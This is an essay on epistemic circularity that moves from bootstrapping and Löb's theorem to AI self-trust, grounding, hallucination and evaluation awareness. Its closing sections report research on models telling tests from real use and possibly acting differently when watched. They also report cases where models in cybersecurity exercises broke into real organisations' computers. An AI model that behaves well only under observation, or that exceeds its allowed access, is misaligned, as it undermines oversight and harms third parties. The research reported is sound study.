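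Alston admits that the argument could never persuade anyone who really doubted perception, because they would reject its premises. It could help someone who relied on perception in practice but had begun to wonder whether they had good reasons to. By 1993 he was less satisfied. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he wrote that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread", because crystal-ball gazing, if it were reliable, could prove its own reliability in the same way. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that Alston was right to be uneasy, and that his view has costs he did not notice.

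### Roxanne's gauge

Alston's result fits most naturally with *reliabilism*, the externalist view that a reliable process justifies a belief even if the person cannot show that the process is reliable. Reliabilists answer the regress by denying that every justified belief needs a reason behind it. If my eyes are reliable, my belief that the cup is there is justified, even if I cannot answer the sceptic's next "why?"

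In 2000 Jonathan Vogel tried to show that this makes justification too easy to get. In his example, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but, as Titelbaum describes her in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she has no justification for believing that it is reliable and none for believing that it isn't. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge is right. After doing this every day for a while, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

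Each step uses a reliable process. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is also reliable, so according to reliabilism she is justified in believing that the tank is full. Combining two beliefs and generalising from many cases are reliable too, so she ends up with a justified belief that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against anything else. Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*.

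We can see what is wrong by giving Roxanne a broken gauge that always reads "full":

| Day | Fuel in the tank | Working gauge | Gauge stuck at "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | full | full |
| 2 | ¾ | ¾ | full |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | full |
| 4 | ¼ | ¼ | full |
| Readings that are right | | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Readings Roxanne counts as right | | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

She would score four out of four whether or not her gauge worked. Since the score is equally likely either way, by Bayes' theorem it cannot change the odds that the gauge works. Suppose she checked the gauge against a dipstick instead. If a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95 per cent of the time and a broken one 25 per cent of the time, five agreements in a row multiply the odds that the gauge works by (0.95/0.25)^5, or about 790.

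Reliabilists can say that Roxanne's argument fails only because it could not convince anyone who doubted the gauge. But nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Roxanne doesn't know whether it works, and it still seems that she cannot find out by this argument.

*Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* sets out Stewart Cohen's version of the same problem, which concerns colour vision. Someone looks at a series of cards. The first looks red, so they believe that it is red, and they note that its colour matches how it looks. After doing this with enough cards, they conclude that their colour vision is reliable. The problem affects dogmatists as well as reliabilists, because dogmatists also say that a person can learn a card's colour by looking, without first having reason to trust their eyes.

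The colour test is slightly better than Roxanne's, however, because it can fail. Cohen allows that if colours seemed to change from moment to moment, the person would have reason to distrust their eyes, so seeing stable colours is some evidence that their eyes are reliable. But he thinks this evidence is not enough, because a person to whom red things always looked green would notice nothing wrong.

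Suppose I start out 50 per cent confident that my vision is reliable, 25 per cent that it is erratic, and 25 per cent that it is wrong in some consistent way. I look around for a while, and everything I see is coherent. This practically eliminates the erratic hypothesis, so my confidence that my vision is reliable rises to about 67 per cent, and my confidence that it is consistently wrong rises to about 33 per cent. The odds between the two are still 2 to 1, and they would stay there however long I looked. So perception can pass some tests of its own reliability, but this kind of test cannot provide evidence against the hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat, because that is a hypothesis of consistent error.

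Cohen considers blocking bootstrapping with the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if they know that it is reliable. The principle has to require that they know this *first*, or Roxanne could gain both kinds of knowledge at once by the same steps. But this brings back the problem of the criterion. A reasoner must know some truths before knowing that any source is reliable, but must know that a source is reliable before learning any truths from it, so a reasoner who has to meet both requirements can know nothing.

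The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory, and that most philosophers would rather have knowledge come too easily than not at all. There may be a middle position, in which reliabilists hold that Roxanne is justified in her beliefs about the fuel, but that a check which could not have come out badly adds nothing to the case for the gauge. They would then have to explain why she cannot combine her justified beliefs to reach a justified conclusion, as people normally can. They would also have to give up Alston's hope of using perception's record to justify believing it reliable, at least as a way to rule out consistent error.

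### A machine that reasons by proof

Reasoning seems to be in a better position than eyesight, since a mathematical proof doesn't depend on whether the reasoner is a brain in a vat. Suppose a machine accepts only statements that can be proved by fixed rules from a fixed list of axioms, including those of ordinary arithmetic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to represent statements and proofs as numbers, so "There is a proof of A" becomes a claim about numbers, which the machine can reason about like any other. Logicians write this claim as □A.

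To express confidence in its own proofs, the machine would need to prove

□A → A

for every statement A, which means that if there is a proof of A, then A is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that it can do this only where it is no use:

If a system proves □A → A, then it proves A.

For example, the machine can prove that if "2 + 2 = 4" has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 4, because it can prove 2 + 2 = 4 anyway. If it could prove the same for a conjecture it had not settled, it could then prove the conjecture. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

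It follows that the machine cannot vouch for all its proofs:

1. Suppose that the system proves □A → A for every statement A.
2. Then it proves that if "0 = 1" has a proof, 0 = 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, it proves that 0 = 1.
4. So it proves a falsehood, and since it also proves that 0 is not equal to 1, it is inconsistent.

A consistent system that includes arithmetic therefore cannot prove, for every statement, that having a proof makes the statement true.

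Löb's theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves □A → A, and form a second system by adding the axiom "A is false". The second system can prove that A has no proof in the first, because if it had one, A would be true. But if A has no proof in the first system, adding "A is false" cannot lead to a contradiction. The second system can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to the first system produces a contradiction, the first system proves A.

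Everything the system proves may still be true despite Löb's theorem. A stronger system may be able to prove that the first one is sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness, so requiring a proof of soundness for every system leads to Sextus's regress. The theorem also does not apply directly to people, unless their reasoning amounts to deriving theorems from a fixed list of axioms.

Even if the theorem did not rule it out, a machine's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is sound. Trusting such a proof would be like taking the word of Reid's man that he is honest.

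### Trusting one's later self

The theorem causes trouble for designers of artificial agents. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that may act on a statement only after proving it. The machine learns that another machine, which uses the same axioms, has proved A. It can conclude that A has a proof (□A) but not that A is true, because it lacks the step from □A to A. It has the same problem with its own future conclusions. Weaver thinks designers could easily handle both cases by changing the conditions under which the machine may act.

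Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) why an agent needs this kind of trust. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans a route but not every step, and leaves the rest to their later self. An agent that learns, or that builds a more capable successor, likewise has to rely on conclusions it cannot yet work out. If it trusts them because it trusts proofs in general, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. If it trusts its later self without any reason, it may run into the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent has to press a button some day, but any day will do. Each morning it reasons that it can wait because its later self will press the button tomorrow, so it never does.

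Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the theorem also holds when □ means "the agent knows that", provided that knowledge meets certain conditions. A designer can avoid the theorem by choosing a logic that drops one of these conditions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces proof with a weaker requirement, that a self-improving AI system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period.

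The most developed alternative, the theory of *logical induction* that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces proof with probability. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, much as a betting market sets prices, and revises them while a separate program slowly works through the proofs. The probabilities are good in the sense that no bettor with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits by betting at them while risking a limited sum. They proved that such an algorithm comes to trust its later self. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it now gives the statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more.

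This does not lead to inconsistency in the way □A → A does. When A is "0 = 1", the algorithm can accept that if it ever became 90 per cent confident in A, A would be about 90 per cent likely, because it can also be almost certain that it will never become so confident. A proof system cannot do the same, since proving that it will never prove 0 = 1 would mean proving its own consistency. Gödel's result rules out that proof but allows the algorithm to be almost certain.

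An algorithm that assigns probabilities can also handle statements that refer to themselves. Take the statement "The algorithm gives this statement a probability below 50 per cent". If the algorithm detected that it gave the statement 20 per cent, it could infer that the statement was true and that 20 per cent was much too low. If it detected that it gave 80 per cent, it could infer that the statement was false. Over time, its probability settles very close to 50 per cent, and it remains uncertain whether the exact figure is above or below that.

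*Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes how a probabilistic reasoner might become confident in its own axioms. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, can prove that each finite selection of them is consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so a reasoner that was almost sure about every finite selection could be almost sure about ZFC as a whole. It would have to change its mind if somebody found a contradiction.

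This is a good answer to Löb's theorem, but it does not remove Alston's circle. The program that works through the proofs does for the algorithm what a dipstick would do for Roxanne, supplying answers that do not depend on the algorithm's own estimates. Someone who doubts the proofs will not be reassured, and we have no such program for questions about what lies outside our experience. Garrabrant and his colleagues also used ordinary mathematical reasoning to prove that their algorithm deserves its own trust.

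### Which assumptions should an artificial reasoner start with?

Writers on AI *alignment*, the problem of building AI systems whose aims fit human interests, have debated how much this matters. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) holds that the problem of the criterion is probably insoluble. Worley recommends accepting a few unprovable assumptions and, since nobody can assess how likely they are to be true, choosing them by how bad it would be if they were false. Worley thinks the worst mistake is to believe that an alignment method works when it does not, so designers should choose the assumptions that make this mistake least likely.

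Worley applies the rule to whether there are moral facts. Suppose there are none, but designers build a system that treats the Golden Rule as one. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. It would be easy to please them both, but the system reasons that Alice wants other people to go without cake, so by the Golden Rule she must want to go without it herself. It reasons the same way about Bob, and neither gets any dessert. Worley recommends leaving the question of moral facts open, because a system that did so could notice what Alice and Bob want.

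This is sensible advice about moral facts, but it only helps a reasoner who already trusts its perception and reasoning. Worley relies on both to predict how people and machines behave, and so to work out what happens to Alice and Bob under each assumption. Comparing these outcomes can help a reasoner choose between assumptions about one question while keeping everything else fixed. But like the practical arguments for assuming an external world, it gives no reason to think the chosen assumption is true.

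Commenting on a later essay, Worley (2021), *The Problem of the Criterion*, Abram Demski objects that it mixes several problems together. If the question is how anyone can know something with *certainty*, Demski thinks the sceptic is right that nobody can, but that this should not trouble anyone who reasons with probabilities. Demski takes the regress, another of these problems, as a warning against asking for three things that cannot go together: that every belief has a justification, that justifications never form a circle, and that they never go on forever.

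Demski adds that people who fail to justify their knowledge do not lose it, because they go on thinking as before. An agent that can rewrite itself is in more danger, since it might delete whatever it cannot justify. But there is no probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, so Demski thinks such an agent can trust itself well enough if it does not insist on perfect trust. Worley concedes that knowledge can exist without anyone having justified it, but still holds that uncertainty is fundamental.

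Demski seems right about Löb's theorem and about certainty, but the claim that only people who seek certainty have a problem goes too far. Someone who wants to know only whether they are more likely to be in the kitchen than in the vat still needs prior probabilities, which the rules of probability do not supply.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that the justification is circular. In a 2008 essay, he argued that we should examine our ways of reasoning with the best reasoning we have, since we have nothing better to use. For example, someone asking whether to keep preferring simple theories should use everything they know about the world, even though they learned much of it by preferring simple theories. Demski agrees, but notes that the essay does not explain how to distinguish good circular reasoning from bad.

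A loop of this kind is worth more than Roxanne's if it could change the reasoner's view. Some ways of reasoning do fail by their own standards. Nobody has seen the rule "believe only what you have seen", so anyone who followed it would have to give it up. Science has also corrected itself in this way, for instance when psychologists used experiments to discover that experimenters' expectations can bias their results. Passing such a test therefore counts for something, but some absurd methods pass too. Yudkowsky imagines beings who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their standards is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time.

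### What a network cannot unlearn

Some writers on AI compare Wittgenstein's hinges to what a neural network's designers fix before training. Suppose a network estimates from photographs of two children whether they are siblings. If Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's, so the answer should not depend on which photograph comes first. A network can acquire this symmetry in two ways.

Suppose the network represents each photograph with 100 numbers. It calculates a score by multiplying every number from the first photograph by every number from the second and adding up the 10,000 products, each with its own weight. With one more adjustable number for the starting point of the scale, it has 10,001 numbers to learn. If the training photographs are good enough, it may learn to give equal weights to products that combine the same two positions in opposite order, and its answers will no longer depend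 on which photograph comes first.

Alternatively, the designers can force matching pairs to share a weight. This leaves 5,051 numbers to learn, and the network's answers cannot depend on the order, whatever photographs it sees. The two networks might behave identically when tested on children's faces, but further training could make only the first network's answers depend on the order.

The symmetry built into the second network resembles a hinge because the network never tests it and every estimate relies on it. But building in an assumption is no evidence that it is true. The designers could just as easily have built in the assumption that siblings always have the same hair colour, and the network could not have discovered the error. Evolution may similarly have given people some assumptions they cannot unlearn.

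Artificial reasoners differ from us in that someone else can usually check what their designers built in. The network cannot find out whether the sibling relation is symmetrical, but its designers know that it is, and they can compare the network's estimates with birth records. A person can therefore establish that a machine is reliable without circularly relying on the machine's own reasoning. They still have to rely on their own perception and reasoning, so the circularity remains in their own case.

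### When self-correction discards sound conclusions

A reasoner that cannot prove its own reliability might still try to find its mistakes by judging each of its conclusions and withdrawing those it judges unjustified. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this can make an agent worse at separating good reasoning from bad.

Agolli describes an AI agent that examines some software and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but identifies no specific error. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning. If the agent keeps its conclusion anyway, it believes something it judges itself unjustified in believing. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, and many think it irrational. A designer could prevent it with a *veto*,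 a rule that makes the agent drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

To see what the veto does, Agolli imagines a thousand conclusions that have received such a warning. The warning is right nine times out of ten, so 900 conclusions come from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping a defective one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. An agent with no other information should drop them all, because keeping them would score −800.

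But suppose that the agent has an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, which is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Suppose also that its self-assessment cannot use this signal but has a separate clue of its own, such as a quick check of the inference, and approves a conclusion when the check is favourable. The cases divide as follows:

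| Signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective | The agent, without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | approves | 38 | 1 | keeps |
| present | rejects | 57 | 44 | keeps |
| absent | approves | 2 | 19 | drops |
| absent | rejects | 3 | 836 | drops |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the thousand cases, but 836 of these are defective conclusions that the agent would have dropped anyway. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. With the veto, the agent discards 57 sound conclusions along with 44 defective ones, and its score falls from 50 to 37.

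Agolli does not conclude that the agent should ignore its self-assessment. Of the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps despite its own disapproval, 44 are defective, compared with 1 in 39 of those it approves. Suppose that the agent reports its conclusions to others, with reports scored as before, and can first check any conclusion at a loss of 0.2 points. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and reporting only the sound ones would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. The approved conclusions are hardly worth checking because so few are defective. So the agent does best to keep the disputed conclusions and treat its disapproval as a reason to check them.

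An agent with no other information does better to keep the conclusions that carry the signal only if the signal is more than 9 times as likely to be present when the reasoning is sound as when it is defective. In Agolli's example it is 19 times as likely. If it were present in half the sound cases and a tenth of the defective ones, the agent would keep 50 sound conclusions and 90 defective ones, and would do better to drop everything. Agolli says that no study has yet measured a signal for sound reasoning, as opposed to correct answers, or shown that an existing system works like the imagined one. The closest evidence is that researchers can sometimes detect a language model's errors better from its internal states than by asking the model. In one comparison, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection from internal states scored 0.85 and the model's own judgment scored 0.74.

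The example therefore shows that enforced self-correction can destroy correct beliefs, but not how often it does. Sometimes the veto would be right. Agolli describes an auditing agent that finds two entries with the same identifier in a company's ledger and concludes that the company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger often repeat. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. The disagreement alone doesn't distinguish this agent from the one that found the security flaw. Rewarding agents for agreeing with themselves might improve the auditor's reasoning, or might only train its self-assessment to approve whatever it concludes.

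When two parts of an agent disagree, somebody has to compare both with the facts in many such cases to find out which to trust, as Roxanne could have done with a dipstick. The agent can do this itself if it has access to the facts. For example, it could try the suspected attack on a copy of the software and see whether it works, provided that it sees the attack's actual result.

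## What contact with the world does a language model have?

An AI agent can check its conclusions only against the inputs it receives. Most current agents rely on a *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. It receives all its inputs as *tokens*, short pieces of text or images that a program has turned into numbers. It resembles a brain in a vat in that others choose nearly all of its inputs. But it learns from text that people wrote, and many of those people had seen what they described, whereas the vat's computer can invent its signals.

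### What comes through the slot

A language model learns about the world through testimony, in the form of its training text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes models trained on hundreds of billions of words, including much of what people have put on the internet. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them, and a language model learns about cups in roughly the same way.

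Testimony can be wrong or out of date. If a hundred websites copy one mistaken date, that date becomes a hundred times as common in the training text but is no better supported. After training, the model cannot go back to the pages to see which sites copied which, because only the network's adjusted weights remain.

The current conversation can mislead a model too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) report in *Deflating Deflationism* that early or smaller models often answered "Two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Noah built the Ark, and people often miss this as well. A model can catch the mistake if it has learned the story from its training text, but it can't catch a user misstating their own age in the same way, because it receives no other information about their age.

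Many models also accept images. A program converts a picture into numbers that the network can relate to those for words. A photograph depends less than a description on what someone believed about the scene. But an image may be old, edited or generated by another AI system, and a perfect forgery would give the model the same numbers as a genuine photograph.

*Tools* are programs that a model can call, for example to search the web, run code or read a thermometer. They give the model its most direct contact with the present, because they can return answers that nobody wrote in advance. The model can also use them to experiment, for instance by saving a file and then listing the folder to check that the file is there. But the results come back as more tokens. If the thermometer has failed or the service returns yesterday's reading, the model can receive the same "18°C" that a correct reading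 would give. A developer can also replace the live system with a program that makes up plausible results.

Software usually labels each piece of text as coming from the user or from a tool. The label shows which program inserted the text, but not whether the text is true. One person may also control several sources at once. Someone setting up a test can write the conversation, choose the images and fake the tools, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are accurate, much as the vat's computer could make sight and touch agree. The model's training text is often the best independent check, though models still sometimes misjudge whether a setting is real.

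### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Even accurate text would tell a model little about the world if the words meant nothing to it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. They could look up one string of shapes and find another, but they would never learn what any of the shapes stood for. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of this problem the vector grounding problem, because neural networks compute with *vectors*, which are lists of numbers.

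They think some language models can solve it, if two conditions hold. The model must be causally connected to the things its words are about, and the uranium example suggests that this connection can run through other people. The model must also have a history that makes getting those things right part of its function. Text prediction does not obviously provide this, since a model that only predicts text succeeds when it predicts a falsehood that somebody wrote. But developers usually also train chatbots with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes highly ranked answers more likely. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model's success depends on how the world is.

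Richer data would not be enough without such a standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that learns to predict recordings of everything people saw, heard and did in their lives. It would connect the word "cup" with sights and movements far better than a text-only model could, but its task would still be to predict recordings. They conclude that a text-only model with the right feedback may refer to cups, while a model trained only to match pictures with captions may not.

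Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words also need the right intentions behind them. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. If intentions determine what "bat" means, and a language model has none, then nothing determines what "bat" means in its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. Readers supply the meaning, and they can often learn something by doing so.

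Defenders of reference reply that a speaker can borrow reference from other people. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this but add Saul Kripke's condition that the borrower must intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when using it for the pet.

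Both sides can therefore agree that a causal chain runs from Peano through many texts to the model. They disagree about whether the model also needs something like an intention to use the name as others do, and whether it has one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it has none, partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only at the start of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the network updates each word's vector at every layer, using the words around it, so the vector for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

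Goldstein and Levinstein survey the leading theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet their main conditions, such as having internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the model does. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to have beliefs, desires and intentions. So a reader could accept their case for representation and still agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about the model's words, if words need intentions to have meaning.

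Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to giving feedback a special role. Suppose a text predictor is already so good that training with feedback changes none of its weights. The networks before and after this training are identical, yet on Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument only the later one clearly refers to things in the world. If people then copy both, whether a copy refers depends on which file it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd, but history makes this sort of difference elsewhere. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, and Putnam's Oscar and Toscar are alike inside, yet their word "water" refers to different liquids.

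Søgaard thinks reference can come from both sources. Colour words may refer mainly because of how the model organises them, while names may depend more on who used them and for whom. He also distinguishes weak reference, to a representation of the world such as a set of images, from strong reference, to the world itself. He thinks the experiments support at least weak reference, but someone worried about the external world would want strong reference.

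If a model's words refer through the people who wrote its training text, it could ask whether it was in a simulation and mean what we mean, unlike Putnam's lifelong brain in a vat, which could not think about vats at all. But reference would not make the model reliable, as Lucy's false sentence about Peano shows.

### Does a model represent its surroundings?

A *world model* is an internal model that lets a system predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that such a model needs to copy only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose.

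Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained *probes*, separate programs that try to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the activity to change the state of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using this information to predict moves.

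Other researchers found that Llama-2, which was trained only on text, encodes where places are and when events happened. But later work suggested that the Othello model also relies on a collection of rules of thumb. Another team found that models could do well on standard tests even when their internal maps were incoherent.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that certain capable agents must have learned a model of their environment. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 35 per cent of pushes. We offer it a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

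- press the red button, and then have the door open *at most* k times in the next 20 pushes, or
- press the blue button, and then have the door open *more than* k times in the next 20 pushes.

The better choice is blue when k is 6, with about a 58 per cent chance of success, and red when k is 7, with about a 60 per cent chance. A robot that always makes the better choice will switch from blue to red at 7. Anyone who watches it can infer that the door opens about 7 times in 20, or 35 per cent of the time, without looking at the door or inside the robot.

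The theorem also covers imperfect agents. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n steps, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. We can then estimate any probability P in its environment with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. So an agent that succeeds at longer tasks must have a more accurate model.

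The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state of the environment and doesn't choose at random. Few real settings are like this. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. They add that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

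In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals he considers concern the real states of the environment, so an agent can reach one without being able to tell that it has. He notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could do as well as possible without knowing the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the related point that different hidden processes can produce identical observable behaviour.

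The theorem would hold equally well in a perfect simulation, because the proof depends on the chances of moving from one state to another, not on what the states are made of. If a simulated door also opens on 35 per cent of pushes, the robot will switch buttons at the same point. If Chalmers is right that claims about physical things are claims about structure, the robot's model captures most of what there is to know about the door. But nothing in the robot's choices shows whether it is in the building or in the simulation.

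### Why chatbots invent facts

A world model does not help with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce text like its training text. If it can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will produce some false ones, even if every sentence it learned from was true. The paper shows that the share of such facts the model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

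Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90 per cent likely to be right. The person deciding whether to believe in an external world faced the same trade-off between risking an error and withholding judgment.

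*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) mentions two other explanations for why models invent answers. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so their feedback can reward pleasing falsehoods. The other is a proof that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. But Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always replied "I don't know" would invent nothing, so the proof does not make invention unavoidable. Models also have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

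Guessing makes a model's answers less useful as evidence, even if it doesn't change how much the model knows. Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right. The first gets 24 wrong and declines 16, so about 71 per cent of its answers are right. The second gets 2 wrong and declines 38, so about 97 per cent of its answers are right. A test that counts only correct answers gives both models the same score, but the second model's answers are much better evidence.

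### When a guess becomes evidence

A language model usually generates one token at a time, and the software adds each token to the input before the model generates the next, so the model also receives information through its own output.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography, and the model's best guess at the person's date of birth, 12 March 1941, has a 30 per cent chance of being right. It writes "born on 12 March 1941", because biographies normally give a date. Two paragraphs later, it needs the person's age at a wedding in June 1975 and calculates 34 from the date above. The model has now used its guess as a premise, worded just as a fact from the user might be. Kalai and colleagues list such "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have proposed.

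The risk grows when an agent saves notes for later use. If a later session treats the notes as 95 per cent reliable, its confidence in the date rises from 30 to 95 per cent without any new evidence. Checking the biography against the notes would not help, since both contain the same guess. Roxanne made the same mistake with her fuel gauge, but she had an instrument to read, while the agent had only its guess.

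A chatbot's hallucination starts to resemble a perceptual one when the model's output becomes part of its input. An invented date, for example, begins as an error in the output, with nothing misleading in the input. Once it is part of the input, it appears to be information about something outside the model, but that thing isn't there. People who imagined stripes in a noisy picture and then reported seeing them made a similar mistake about where their experience came from.

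The model's internal signals of uncertainty might have shown that the date was a guess, but a later reader sees only the words "born on 12 March 1941". A developer can reduce the problem by training the model to write "12 March 1941 (a guess, no source found)", so that the reader can discount the date or search for it. A page that gives the same date confirms it only if the page's writer did not take the date from the biography.

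## How well do AI systems judge whether their surroundings are real?

Unlike most people, AI systems have a practical reason to wonder whether they are in a simulation, because developers use simulations to train and test them. Developers need to know how a model behaves when a mistake could hurt someone, and they can't safely find out with real bank accounts or patients. Testers therefore write emails from invented colleagues, build imitation company networks, and make programs that imitate the output of real tools. They try to make all this look real because they want to learn what the model would do if it were.

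A model that recognises a test may behave well only because someone is watching. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may also behave badly because nothing it does there has consequences. In either case, the test no longer shows how the model behaves in ordinary use. Mistaking ordinary use for a test is more dangerous. A trainee pilot who wrongly believes she is in a flight simulator might stall the engines to see what happens.

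These simulations are imperfect and contain clues that they aren't real, unlike the one in the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. Researchers also know which settings are real, so they can check a model's judgments.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 records of chats and of AI agents at work. Half came from tests and half from ordinary use, and the models had to say which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the results as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

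The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the records of agents, where two human reviewers scored 0.996. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the humans scored 0.81. The models noticed clues such as standard formatting and artificial-looking web pages, and some could name the specific test.

The models also guessed "test" too often, and newer models were no better in this respect. The scale does not measure this bias because it depends only on how a model ranks the records. A model that gave every test a 90 per cent chance of being a test, and every ordinary conversation a 70 per cent chance, would score a perfect 1 even though it judged every conversation to be a test.

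Li and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with 12 models and 746 records. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The models tended to rate records of ordinary use as more genuine when Anthropic's Claude models had written the replies than when GPT or Gemini models had. All of these records were genuine, so the models were partly judging the style of the answers instead of the situation. The experiment tested only whether models can tell when asked, not whether they would raise the question themselves.

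A bias towards judging situations to be tests does more harm when tests are rare. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real situations for tests. If half the situations it meets are tests, its conclusion that it is in a test will be correct about 82 per cent of the time. If only one in a thousand is a test, that conclusion will be correct less than half a per cent of the time. A habit that works well in training could therefore mislead the model badly once the public is using it.

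### Exercises that were not sealed

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes three cases of the dangerous mistake of taking real systems for simulated ones. Each began as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model searches an invented network for a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the internet accessible, and the models broke into computers belonging to real organisations. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million records turned up no others as serious.

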